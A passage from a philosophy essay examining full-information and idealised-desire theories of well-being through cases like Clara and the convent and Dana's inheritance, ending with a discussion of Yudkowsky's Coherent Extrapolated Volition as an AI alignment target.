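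### Different ways of being informed

Velleman raises a problem that would remain even if informed advisors were possible. In a passage that Campbell quotes, he observes that nobody can actually know everything, so a person would need a considerably altered mind to do so, and that "there may be many different alterations that would do the trick". Clara might want one thing after one set of alterations and something else after another. The question of what she would want if she knew everything would then have no single answer, even though each altered Clara would know all the facts.

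The same thing can happen with a single fact, even if a person pictures it as often and as vividly as Brandt requires. Suppose Clara learns that as a nun she would get up at five every morning for forty years to sing with the other sisters. She might picture bare feet on a cold stone floor, or the first notes in a silent chapel. Both pictures are vivid and accurate, but the first puts her off and the second attracts her. Using both does not help much, because she still has to know how long to dwell on each and, if the order matters, which to picture last.

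Even living the life may not settle the matter. The nun will experience five o'clock in her own way, but she may experience it differently at twenty-five and at sixty, and Clara-Plus still has to recall all those mornings somehow when the life is over. A defender could choose one way of informing people and build it into the definition. That would give a definite answer, but Campbell warns that the choice risks being arbitrary or made for the sake of the results. To avoid this, the defender needs to explain why that way gives a truer picture than the others, which is difficult when we have to call both pictures accurate, as we do in Clara's case.

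### Asking for less information

Learning a single fact can improve someone's desires without their having to experience another life. Loeb imagines wanting to see a man hanged and then learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. The desire disappears, and the change is obviously for the better. Much of the appeal of full-information accounts comes from such cases, but the fact that some information improves our desires does not show that all of it would make them as good as they could be.

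Norlin makes a similar suggestion about Rosati. He thinks her arguments work only against theories on which full information means everything there is to know about a person's options. He thinks she might accept a theory on which it means everything the person is capable of knowing, or something similar. She writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Sobel regards informed-desire accounts as the most plausible existing theories of well-being, despite his objections to them.

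He also points out that Williams and Lewis already require less. Lewis's account is still somewhat vulnerable, because it requires completely accurate imagining, and an outsider may be unable to imagine a life of faith that accurately. But Lewis considers one supposed value at a time, so nobody has to imagine every possible life.

Accepting limited information means denying that an advisor must know what each life would be like. The most obvious problem is the case of the undiscovered poison. A mixed standard could avoid this by giving Clara-Plus all the facts of chemistry and medicine, but only as much acquaintance with other lives as Clara herself could achieve. It would work less well where the experience itself matters. Sobel mentions someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to. That person could find out by trying a slice, whereas Clara has no similar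 way to try forty years of faith. If nothing she could do would show her what those years would be like, then on the mixed standard, how much she would have come to love them makes no difference to her good.

A defender might instead accept that the two lives cannot be ranked, and that neither is better for Clara. This is not absurd, since many people would say the same about their own big decisions, and the theory would still settle all the easier comparisons. But it would give no guidance on some of the choices where people most want advice, such as those Rosati opens her paper with, between a religious life and a secular one, or between the arts and business.

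Shemmer reaches a less demanding advisor by a different argument. He thinks Sobel and Rosati's argument succeeds against Railton's view as usually stated, but claims that the only coherent reading of the view avoids it, though he does not explain why. On this reading, an informed self may want for the actual person only what it would be reasonable for that person to start wanting once she heard the advice. So there must be a justification that she, or someone she has reason to trust, could follow. Suppose Clara's informed self, Clara-Plus, has a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. Clara-Plus would like Clara to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for Clara to convert just because Clara-Plus has, so the advice doesn't count.

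Shemmer's account might answer the objection. On this account, an experience can support advice only if it bears on goals that the person already has or should have, and only if others could in principle check it. What a life is like from the inside often fails these tests. Clara-Plus could therefore rarely use her knowledge of what lives are like, so it matters much less whether she knows this about every life.

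However, Shemmer shows that this has unwelcome consequences. Suppose a man wants to see an action film, goes to one, and has a terrible time. His informed self has also seen it and knows that he would have enjoyed a drama much more. But it was a good action film, and nothing the man could have checked beforehand would have given him reason to choose the drama. The informed self therefore cannot justify recommending the drama, so on this theory we cannot say it would have been better for him. The same goes for a bigot whose life would improve enormously if he lost his hatred of gay people, but who would think anyone who told him so was lying or out of their mind. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either this account of well-being or our intuitions about such cases. For the bigot at least, it seems much more reasonable to give up the account.

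### Several advisors in place of one

If no single mind can appreciate both of Clara's lives, perhaps two minds could appreciate one each. crazy88 and a co-author develop an idea like this, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They imagine simulating many versions of a person, which start from different times in her life and develop along different paths. Some of these versions then sit in a parliament, where they trade with one another and vote on what she should do.

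The two authors are discussing a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an AI to work out what people would wish for if they knew more and thought faster. They offer the parliament as a way for an AI to find out what someone values, not as a definition of what is good for her. The difference matters because a definition has to give a plausible and unambiguous answer in every case, whereas a method of discovery can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

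In Clara's parliament, the nun and the doubter would both have seats. Neither would need to know the other's life from the inside, so nobody would have to forget anything or cope with remembering it. On this proposal, no single point of view can contain every life, but lives can be ranked without one. Sobel also objects that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has a different informed self at each moment, and these selves may disagree. The parliament gives them a procedure for deciding.

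crazy88 and the co-author are frank about the drawbacks. No member can compare her own life with all the others, so each may value parts of hers too highly or not highly enough. They think that this might be fatal to a definition of a person's good, though perhaps not to a method for an AI. Someone must also decide who sits in the parliament. If most of the lives open to a person would drive her insane, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". It is easy enough to justify excluding the insane, but the doubter might want to exclude the nun as a fanatic, and a rule for settling that dispute would need some standard other than Clara's informed wishes. Finally, simulations accurate enough to be useful might be moral agents, with claims of their own on whoever created them.

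Voting may not settle much either. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer being unmarried, and that if she stays unmarried she will prefer being married. In a parliament of two, each self would vote for the other's life. Clara's selves are more likely to vote for their own lives, but each life would still get one vote. The stronger preference could prevail if both could be measured on a common scale. But comparing the strength of preferences between different selves is much like comparing it between different people, which is notoriously difficult.

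Trades work best when members care about different things. The doubter might let the nun have daily prayer in exchange for a large library. But it is hard to compromise on whether to believe, and a half-hearted faith might disappoint them both. Clara as she is now could have the casting vote, but she knows less about either life than the two members she would be choosing between.

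## Why a better-informed self should have authority over us

Suppose Clara-Plus can exist after all. She knows both lives as well as anyone could, she has a single settled preference, and she wants Clara to stay out of the convent. Clara longs to go in and might ask why Clara-Plus's preference should count for more than her own. She would happily take Clara-Plus's word about how often the sisters quarrel, as she would take a friend's. But idealising subjectivism goes much further, because it implies that staying out is better for Clara because Clara-Plus wants it for her.

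### Enoch and the watch

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch argues that subjectivists have no good answer to Clara. The argument, as Sobel presents it, starts from a comparison with a watch. Someone can make a watch a more reliable guide to the time by charging the battery or having the mechanism cleaned. It makes sense to do this because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and this reason to charge the battery would disappear.

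Enoch presents subjectivists with a dilemma. If informed attitudes detect value, it is obvious why we should inform them, since a better-informed person is a better detector. But then some things must be valuable whatever anyone wants, and subjectivism is false. If attitudes instead create value, Clara's present desires seem just as able to create it as improved ones, and there is no obvious reason to improve them. A subjectivist could go back to relying on actual desires, but Enoch thinks the resulting theory gets far too many cases wrong. In one of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. It is hard to believe that the marriage would be good for her.

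Subjectivists might say they idealise because doing so gives the right verdict in cases like this. Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that it does. But he thinks many theories could give the right verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Patching a theory of actual desires by adding information wherever it goes wrong looks ad hoc.

Lewis appeals to how people actually make up their minds. When they are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust the desires they then have. Enoch replies that most people are unreflective realists about value. If so, the best explanation of this habit is that they think vivid imagining is a good way to detect value, even if there is none to detect.

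A subjectivist can, however, say that ordinary thinking about value is confused and propose a replacement that keeps as much of it as possible, including our trust in informed desires. Enoch concedes that his arguments do not damage such a proposal. Sobel points out that Brandt, Railton, Williams and Lewis all offered their accounts in roughly this spirit, so the argument threatens fewer people than it first seems to. But even someone who wants to reform our idea of value should be able to tell Clara why informed desires deserve a special place in the new one.

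### Wanting things as they are

Sobel's own answer develops the thought that if Clara imagines unbroken calm, she wants the convent only as she falsely imagines it. He argues that the most natural way to be a subjectivist is to hold that getting something benefits a person if she wants it. Subjectivists then need to distinguish wanting a thing from merely thinking that one wants it. If a desire would disappear once the person understood what the thing was like, it was in a sense never a desire for that thing. This is why people who get what they asked for sometimes say they didn't really want it. On this view, information makes Clara's desire a better response to the convent as it is, without necessarily bringing the desire closer to some independent truth about what is good for her.

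He compares this to a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The tester might have the taster cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste does not always affect the same flavour. These steps improve the test by improving the taster's knowledge of what it is like to eat each flavour, and the tester can choose them without having any idea which flavour will or should win.

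This is a good answer to the dilemma. Informed desires respond to facts independent of them, just as a good watch does, but these facts are about what an option is like, not how valuable it is. Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose full information to get the verdicts they already wanted. Critics of full-information accounts often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want, so anyone hoping to rig the results would have chosen a more predictable standard.

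The answer works less well for desires that a person does not have yet. The man who would love pineapple but has never tasted it does not want it at all, so he cannot be wanting it under a false description. If he tasted it, he would acquire a desire for pineapple as it really is, but the accuracy of that future desire does not explain why it should count now. Sobel can plausibly say that pineapple suits the man, given what he is like. But this explanation relies on a fact about the man's tastes rather than on the accuracy of the desire.

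The ice cream test may also differ from Clara's case, because everyone who takes it presumably wants a flavour they will enjoy, and the information only helps them get it. The philosopher Donald Hubin would explain disappointment in the same way. He thinks that only actual intrinsic desires matter, and that being disappointed by something is a sign that one never intrinsically desired it. Sobel answers that Enoch cannot use this point, because Enoch asks Hubin, as he asks everyone else, why some desires should count and others not. That is a fair reply to Enoch, but it does not answer someone who agrees with Hubin.

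This rationale supports idealising Clara-Plus only enough to give her an accurate and vivid idea of each life she is comparing. It does not support giving her facts that make no difference to what those lives are like, or unlimited powers of thought beyond what she needs to take the lives in. It also does not help her choose between two accurate pictures of singing at five in the morning. It fits Lewis's account, which requires accurate imagining, better than it fits Railton's.

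Sobel mentions a more ambitious rationale in the spirit of Hume. Even if desires cannot be true or false, the least arbitrary ones are those formed in light of all the facts, because reason has influenced them as much as it can. This rationale would justify requiring full information, but Sobel sets it aside, mainly because he doubts that subjectivists have had it in mind. Hallvard Lillehammer objects that it relies on the idea of being more rational, which is already normative. A subjectivist who hopes to explain all normative ideas in terms of desire cannot simply assume that rational desires have more authority.

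Williams justified his idealisation differently, by claiming that any rational person who deliberates already has a general interest in being factually informed. Information would then have authority over a person because that person wants it. But people sometimes prefer not to know things, such as whether they carry the gene for an incurable disease, and Williams's claim gives no obvious reason to inform them in those cases.

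Dale Dorsey thinks that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked how many different roles it can play in a subjectivist theory. In his view, subjectivism itself requires us to idealise people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. Such a requirement might arise without any appeal to full information. Suppose that Clara prefers the convent on Sundays and university on Mondays, without noticing the conflict. A subjectivist who wants to know which life she favours cannot just read the answer off her desires, and might need to ask what she would favour if she noticed the conflict and thought it through. This rationale answers Enoch well, because the attitudes of a more coherent Clara are evidence of what Clara herself favours. But it justifies only a modest idealisation. It would not justify giving her decades of experience as a nun, since that might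 well change what she favours.

Enoch's rejoinder to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again starts from the fact that philosophers who explain value by our responses rarely count all of our actual responses. This challenge is general enough to apply to any selection among desires, not only to full information. Michael Smith had already made a narrower complaint. He argued that followers of Hume have no reason to prefer what people want themselves to want over whichever desire is strongest, which is a particular problem for Lewis's definition.

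### Advice from a stranger

Enoch also argues that subjectivists' own motives should lead them to base a person's good on actual desires. Railton thinks an account of a person's good should not be "intolerably alienating", so what is good for someone must be able to engage them. Enoch replies that it must engage the actual person. If Lonnie's good has to suit Lonnie, whether it suits Lonnie-Plus seems irrelevant.

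Sobel finds this unconvincing, and he has some good examples. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream but would like it has no reason to feel alienated from that preference. Parents who say "try it, you might like it" are appealing to what would please the child, not to some alien standard. Visitors to a town ask local people which restaurants are good, and it would be very odd to refuse the advice because it might lead to unfamiliar desires. People can also be alienated from desires they already have, as when an addict hates his craving. A theory that gave authority to all of a person's actual desires would therefore not avoid alienation either.

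These examples show that a good need not be alienating just because a person does not want it yet. But in all of them the information changes the person very little. Someone who tries butter pecan is the same as before, with one more flavour to enjoy. Sobel says that the connection to the actual person is secure so long as that person's own motivations respond to the more accurate picture. This condition is sensible, but it is not clear that Clara-Plus meets it, because fifty years of prayer and fifty years of doubt may have replaced Clara's motivations instead of engaging them.

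How strong Zhuang's objection about David and the music festival is depends on why David feels nothing for music. If he would love it as soon as he heard it, he is like the man who has never tasted pineapple, and the objection is weak. But perhaps he would love it only after years of training, which the idealised David has had. Then an evening at the festival would bore the actual David, and it is hard to see how the idealised David's love of music makes it good for him. Railton could say that the idealised David knows this and would not recommend the festival. That reply is right about one evening, but it leaves open whether the years of training would be good for David, since he may have no interest in becoming someone who would be glad of them.

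An advisor does not have to resemble the person she advises. Most people are happy to take advice from a doctor they have never met. They want the doctor's knowledge, but they also assume her goodwill. Tiberius, in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, gives the example of divorced partners, who may know each other better than anyone else does and still be in no position to advise each other, because neither can presume that the other wishes them well. Clara-Plus might likewise know everything about Clara and look back on her with embarrassment, as some adults do on their teenage selves.

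So whether it matters that the advisor is a stranger depends on her role. If Clara-Plus only reports facts about which life would suit Clara, she just needs to be accurate and honest, however much she has changed. But if things are good for Clara because Clara-Plus wants them, the change matters a great deal, since Clara-Plus has this authority only because she is, in some sense, Clara. The worry is therefore more serious for idealising subjectivists than for Railton, who thinks that facts about Lonnie explain both what is good for him and what Lonnie-Plus wants. But Railton then has to say which facts these are when someone has no settled tastes for the advisor to consult.

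Rosati tries to give the actual person a say. In a 1996 paper, she defends what she calls "two-tier internalism". As Sobel describes it, our good depends on what we would want under idealised conditions, but only conditions that we ourselves find authoritative, at least when we are sober and aware. Clara might accept that she should decide about the convent after a year of visits and some honest conversations with people who have left, but not after living through decades of someone else's doubt. If so, on Rosati's view, what she would want after living through that doubt does not determine her good.

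This gives Clara a better answer than she has had so far, because the standpoint has authority over her partly through her own acceptance of it. It also limits the idealisation to what she can recognise as an improvement. But people can reject a standpoint for bad reasons. A cult member may have learned to regard everything outsiders say as poison, and may still believe this when sober. If we ask what he would accept if he knew more about the cult, we are idealising him again, and he can ask why that counts. Sobel also resists the proposal, though he thinks it does much better than Enoch's appeal to actual desires. The proposal may also make convergence harder. If different people find different conditions authoritative, we may have to idealise them in different ways, and they might then disagree even if any single idealisation, applied to all of them, would have made them agree.

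### Knowledge that spoils a desire

Sometimes full information is itself the problem. Allan Gibbard raises such cases against Brandt in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Suppose a man loves having dinner with his friends, but would be too disgusted to eat with them if he were fully and vividly aware of what was happening inside everyone's digestive system. Or suppose a civil servant is honest and content, but would start taking bribes if he dwelt vividly enough on everything the money could buy. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy would extinguish the first man's desire for company at dinner, so Brandt's definition makes that desire irrational. Yet it seems the man would be better off without the disgust, rather than without the desire.

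Treating the informed self as an advisor rather than a model helps with the case of the man at dinner. His informed self may be unable to face another meal in company, but he knows that the actual man has no such trouble and can want him to go on enjoying himself. The change doesn't help as much with the civil servant. Once vivid thoughts of a villa by the sea have corrupted his informed self, that self may also want the actual man to take the bribes, provided he won't get caught. Railton could accept that the bribes would be good for the civil servant but say that taking them would be wrong. But this sounds odd when the man cares about his honesty and wasn't mistaken about anything before he started thinking about villas.

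The cases also challenge Sobel's rationale. The pictures of the villa and the digestive system are both accurate, so the new attitudes are responses to things as they really are. Most people would agree that digestion is irrelevant to the pleasure of eating with friends, and that the man should ignore it. But calling it irrelevant means saying that it should not affect what he wants, which goes beyond making sure that he has the facts. Rosati's theory handles the cases more easily, because neither man would accept, when calm, that he ought to decide what he wants while in the grip of such a picture.

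### Relying on what people already want or value

A subjectivist might conclude that it would be better not to idealise desires at all. In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) rejects the consensus among desire theorists that a person's well-being depends on informed desires, and argues that it depends on actual ones. In terms of Enoch's dilemma, he accepts that attitudes create value without needing to be improved, and denies that this has hopeless consequences.

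Murphy considers two reasons for moving from actual desires to informed ones and thinks both fail. One is that some desires are based on false beliefs. He replies that a theory of actual desires has a principled way of dealing with these. The example of the man with the petrol shows how such a reply might go. He wants gin, and the bottle contains petrol. Those two facts are enough to explain why the drink would be bad for him, without asking what he would want if he knew more.

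The other reason is that a desire seems to lose its importance if a false belief caused it. Murphy sees no reason to discount a desire merely because it began that way. A woman might take up the cello because she wrongly believes that her grandmother played it, and twenty years later love playing and hardly think about her grandmother. It would be strange to say that playing does her no good because of how she came to want it. A full-information account can agree, because learning the truth would probably not put her off. But if the truth would upset her so much that she lost all interest in the cello, the full-information account implies that playing isn't good for her even now, while she still believes the story. Murphy's view implies that it is good for her, which seems at least as plausible.

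Other desires cause more trouble. Heathwood reports that quite a few writers consider the problem of defective desires a decisive objection to such theories, and that Robert Adams calls it "the gravest disadvantage of the theory". Heathwood defends a theory based on actual desires. As Tiberius explains, his theory allows us to criticise a desire because satisfying it will leave the person with less desire satisfaction over their whole life. Sidgwick's champagne drinker does want his champagne, but he will also strongly want not to have a headache the next morning. The woman who marries her high-school sweetheart will spend years wanting not to be married to him.

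This answer works only when a person later has desires that the first desire frustrates. Suppose a girl grows up in a place where nobody expects women to learn anything, and she comes to want only what she will be allowed to have. She gets it and has no complaints. A theory of actual desires implies that her life went very well, unless she would have satisfied more desires in a different life. The full-information account offers a direct way to criticise her situation, since she might have wanted much more if she had known what it was like to study, though she might not have.

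Tiberius idealises less than Railton but more than Murphy. She thinks full information is at best an alienating standard and at worst an incoherent one, and she starts from people's values instead of their desires. In her view, people value something when they have a coordinated pattern of emotions and motivations towards it and regard it as relevant to how their lives are going. A woman who values being a parent plans to spend time with her child, is disappointed when she misses a ballet recital, and considers how she is doing as a parent when she asks herself how her life is going. On Tiberius's theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she succeeds by the standards of her values, as long as those values suit her emotionally, can be realised together, and seem to her to make her life go well.

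The theory can criticise some of a person's values by comparing them with the rest. A person with anorexia may value being thin above everything else, but this conflicts with her health, which she may also value, and even with staying alive, which she must do to fulfil any value. In another of Tiberius's examples, Jane values creativity and accomplishment and has devoted herself to writing novels, for which she has no talent. A friend who wants to help can ask whether Jane could fulfil the same values through another art she is better at, without having to work out what an omniscient Jane would want.

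This gives Tiberius a reasonable reply to Enoch's question about why some attitudes count and others do not. Values matter more than passing desires because people use their values to judge how their lives are going. If improving someone's values means making them fit together and last, she can usually see the point of it from her current point of view. The civil servant also keeps his honesty, unless it conflicts badly with something else he values, because the theory does not test it by exposing him to thoughts of villas.

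But Tiberius's theory may be too lenient in some cases. She objects that actual-desire theories cannot criticise someone who wants nothing but money and power. Suppose that such a man also values nothing else, is good at getting both, and never tires of them. His values fit together, and he believes that they make his life go well. Tiberius can still say that his values do not suit him emotionally, but if he is as cheerful as he seems, it is not clear what evidence there would be for that. The full-information account has the same problem, since he might know everything and still want only money and power.

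The theory also leaves some choices open. Tiberius thinks that a person's values can usually be fitted together in several ways, so several lives would be roughly equally good for them and none would be best. She describes Joe, a gay evangelical Christian who deeply values his church, which completely rejects his sexuality. A friend might urge him to join a different church, but Joe may be unable to stop believing that he would be damned for living as a gay man, or he may not care very much about romance. Tiberius thinks her theory is more plausible because it explains why knowing how to help him is so hard. That is a fair point about friends, but if Joe stayed, he would probably keep his present values, and if he left, he might acquire new ones and fulfil them just as well. To say which life would be better for him, we would have to compare the fulfilment of different values, which is no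 easier than comparing the preferences of Clara's two older selves.

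## Whether idealisation gives a single answer

Clara can defer to her informed self only if there is just one. Velleman's remark that many different alterations could make a mind fully informed suggests that there may be several. So does Sobel's point that a person has a different informed self at each moment of her life. Crazy88 and the co-author note that it seems arbitrary to privilege one of those moments, and that anyone who says all the selves would agree needs an argument. But informed selves could disagree even if they started from the same moment and learned the same things.

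### The same arguments in a different order

Dana has inherited some money and wonders how much of it she should give to strangers in need instead of her family. We can put her view on a scale from 0, where her family gets everything, to 1, where strangers do. She starts at 0.5 and will hear two arguments, one for 0.8 and one for 0.2. She adopts an argument's position if it lies within 0.4 of her current view. Otherwise she dismisses it as too extreme.

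If Dana hears the argument for 0.8 first, she adopts that view because it is only 0.3 away from her own. The argument for 0.2 is now 0.6 away, so she rejects it and stays at 0.8. If she hears the arguments in the reverse order, she moves to 0.2 and rejects 0.8 as too extreme. Hearing either argument again would change nothing. In both cases she has heard everything and has a stable view, but she gives strangers four times as much in the first case as in the second.

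The order would still matter if Dana were more open-minded. If she were willing to consider anything within 0.6 of her view, she would always side with the last argument she heard. If she considered only what lay within 0.2, the order would make no difference, but only because neither argument would move her. She could instead wait until she had heard both arguments and take the average, which is 0.5 in either order. This solves the problem by changing how she responds to information rather than by giving her more of it. She might reasonably ask why she should give the arguments equal weight when one may be much better than the other.

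Her view may also not be stable. If there is also an argument for 0.5, hearing it will move her back to 0.5 from either extreme, and from there she will again accept whichever of the other two arguments she hears next. She would then never settle as long as people kept repeating the arguments.

Full information should also include the fact that the order in which Dana heard the arguments mattered. The Dana who ended at 0.8 can learn that she might easily have ended at 0.2. This might shake her confidence, but she might instead think she was lucky to hear the better argument before the worse one could spoil her judgment, and the Dana who ended at 0.2 can think the same about herself.

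Carlsmith, whose essay on idealised values is the fullest discussion of these problems, points out that ordinary people form their values just as haphazardly. For example, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency, so he moves to Delaware with her and reads Seneca. An idealisation that skipped the process of change might avoid such accidents, but it would not tell us which idealised self we mean. crazy88 and the co-author distinguish an extrapolated self, which results from putting a person through certain changes, from an idealised self, which simply has certain traits, such as knowing everything. Without a process, there is no order to worry about, but "Dana, having understood all the arguments" still describes both Danas equally well.

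Carlsmith thinks followers of Hume should have expected this. If the facts Dana already knows do not determine how she should weigh two things she cares about for their own sake, it is hard to see why the remaining facts would. Something else has to settle the matter, and in this example the order of the arguments does.

### Choosing the procedure

If different procedures give different answers, we need to know which procedures count. A blow to the head can change what people value, but nobody thinks the result has any authority. Carlsmith imagines a harder case, a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now thinks of the book as a kind of brainwashing, but if she read it she would say it had opened her eyes. It is unclear whether her informed self should be someone who has read it.

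One test is whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content. That counts against an orator who could convince his audience of anything. But the novel could pass, since it may work only because of what it says. And people's love of their home towns seems to fail, since most would have loved some other town if they had grown up there, yet few of us think this makes the attachment a mistake.

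A realist can say that a good idealisation procedure is one that tends to reveal what is valuable. Idealising subjectivists cannot say this, because they think there is no independent value to reveal, which is also what gives rise to Enoch's dilemma. They also cannot simply require that the procedure leave the person's values unchanged. That requirement would make sense for a robot with its ultimate goal written in a file, because engineers could make the robot cleverer and check that the file stayed the same. But then they could learn what the robot valued by reading the file, without idealising anything. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such file. Their beliefs, feelings and habits of thought are tangled together, and subjectivists want idealisation to turn them into definite values.

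There are three problems with letting a person's own attitudes determine the procedure, so that the right one for Dana is whichever she now trusts. First, she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about the money. Telling her to settle this by using the best method of reflection would not help, just as it would not help to tell a committee that cannot agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best one. Second, the proposal gives her views about reflection an authority that her other views lack. If she found that her favourite way of reflecting would lead her to stop caring about her family, she might take that as a reason to distrust it. Third, the proposal implies that nobody can be mistaken in trusting a procedure, even someone who trusts one that would protect all his delusions from the evidence.

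We can't rule out such a procedure by saying that he would not trust it if he were idealised, because we would then have to say how to idealise him, which was the original question. Carlsmith's problem of circularity is that we need values to choose the procedure that was supposed to tell us what our values are. Requiring the person who emerges from a procedure to approve of it doesn't help much, because a thorough brainwashing would also leave its victim approving of it.

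We could use further reflection to check each step. For example, ten copies of Dana might think for a thousand years, taking no step that another ten copies would reject after a thousand years of their own. But it is hard to say why we should use ten copies rather than a hundred, or why a third group should not check the second.

As Carlsmith allows, Dana can still sensibly trust a week's thought over a snap decision without having found the best possible procedure for reflection. The circle is a problem for the stronger claim that the result of some procedure makes things valuable for her. That claim requires one particular procedure, or a set of procedures that all give the same result.

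### Living with more than one answer

A subjectivist might count only what all acceptable idealisation procedures agree on. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this. None of the idealised selves he could plausibly become wants to torture cats, so torturing cats would be a mistake for him, even if those selves disagree about other things. Both of Dana's informed selves give at least a fifth of the money to strangers and at least a fifth to her family. If those two selves are the only acceptable results of idealisation, it would be a mistake for her to give everything to strangers or everything to her family.

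This is useful, but it leaves open what she should do between 0.2 and 0.8. It also depends on which procedures are acceptable. If we admit one more procedure that ends at 0, giving the strangers nothing is no longer wrong. The more procedures we admit, the less they are likely to agree on, and if we exclude some to protect the agreement, we need a reason for excluding those ones.

We might accept the gap between 0.2 and 0.8 and say that there is no fact about which amount is right for Dana. Carlsmith points out that many ordinary words are vague, and that some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how much hair a person needs not to be. Small gaps of this kind do little harm. A gap covering most of what Dana cares about would be more serious, because she wanted to know what to value and would learn very little from the theory. She also still has to write the cheques. We can decline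 to say whether a man is bald, but if Dana does nothing, the money stays in her account, which neither informed self recommended.

The remaining possibility is that Dana has to choose. Carlsmith reaches this view through a problem he calls passivity. Suppose a woman believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has full information, she asks what she should do, and the answer is whatever she would do in her present situation. But what she would do is try to do what she should, so she has to ask again. Even with all the facts, she is still waiting to be told what to do. Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person must choose without trying to match any further standard. He thinks subjectivism is closer to existentialism than many of its defenders realise.

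The argument works best against theories that rely on a person's judgments or decisions. As Carlsmith notes, desires may arise without the person having to decide on them. Someone with full information may find that she wants to see the sea, and then there is no loop. So the argument is weaker against Railton and Lewis, who rely on desires, though they would still need to deal with Dana's two stable selves.

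Carlsmith would let people decide for themselves even if every idealisation procedure gave the same answer. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replies that the friend can refuse to follow such a self. What the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. On this view, Dana's informed selves are candidate advisors, and she can decide how much to listen to each.

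This fits our sense that Dana should not have to obey a stranger, but it leaves unclear whether she can choose wrongly. If she cannot, the theory loses much of the appeal of idealisation, which was that it allowed people to be mistaken about what they should value. If she can, there must be some standard that she failed to meet, and we still need to know what it is. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one. He suggests that people are not indifferent between the options, as they would be between two identical tins of soup. That is true, but people can care a great deal about a decision and still have nothing to guide it.

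Dana might defer to the procedures in the hope that they agree. If they do, she gains by deferring. If they don't, one might think she loses nothing, since no answer is better than any other, but this holds only if she has no firm convictions already. If she is devoted to her brother, and a long course of reflection would end that devotion only because of the order of some arguments, she has something to lose by deferring.

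### Coherent extrapolated volition

A philosopher can say that there is no fact about what an informed person would want, but someone designing a machine to act on informed wishes still has to decide what it will do in such cases. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should act on the informed wishes of humankind as a whole, taking into account people's wishes to be better than they are. He starts with a simple case in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not get him what he wants.

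It is much harder to say what Fred would want an AI to do if he were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers. Yudkowsky describes three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy. "Spread" is unpredictability. Dana's wishes have a lot of spread if nothing settles which argument she hears first. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if he had one but would complain if he had none. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now.

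The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and clearly enough. A strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. It should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. In Yudkowsky's view, that might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. Where the future course of humanity is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

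The proposal combines all the responses open to Dana by acting on agreement, tolerating gaps and letting actual people fill them. But before he had finished the essay, Yudkowsky worried that requiring so much agreement would make it too hard to correct the programmers' mistakes. He came to see the extrapolation mainly as a first step, in which the AI would ask what system people wanted to replace it. He also allowed that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final systems, each best by its own standard, and accepted this as long as the result was a nice place to live.

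Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the idea, distinguishes local from general disagreement. If people agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them from the machine and not interfere with their pizzas. If the extrapolation finds no agreement even about the machine, the programmers have probably chosen a silly way of extrapolating and should reconsider it. This advice is sensible, but it uses an answer the programmers already trust to test the procedure, which is the circularity that troubled Carlsmith. Arbital also warns against trying a dozen definitions until one passes, because that one would probably have the best-hidden flaws.

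Leaving people alone works for pizza because each person can have a different topping. It works less well if half of humanity wants to preserve a wilderness and the other half wants to build on it. If the AI does nothing, whoever starts building first decides what happens to the land. A commenter on the Arbital page argues that many people care about what happens in the world, not only about their own lives, and that such wishes almost inevitably compete for resources. The commenter also doubts that there is an obvious way to weight people. One could give every living person an equal say, include everyone who has ever lived, or go by how much influence people have now.

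Giving weight to strong wishes helps some minorities, but it can also help the spiteful. If a small group is passionately opposed to cruelty to animals and most other people hardly care, the group would probably get its way, according to Arbital. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting the danger in a method of bargaining where, if the parties fail to agree, a person chosen at random rules the world. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would create a hell worth −100, and everyone else would create a heaven worth 1. The expected value of failing to agree is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100), or −0.01. That is slightly worse than nothing, so the other 99 per cent would do better to hand over all the world's resources in exchange for a promise not to create the hell. Yudkowsky accepts that this is reason enough not to use the method. But some rule has to determine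 what happens when bargaining fails, and people's extrapolated wishes cannot supply it if bargaining is needed to combine those wishes into a single answer.

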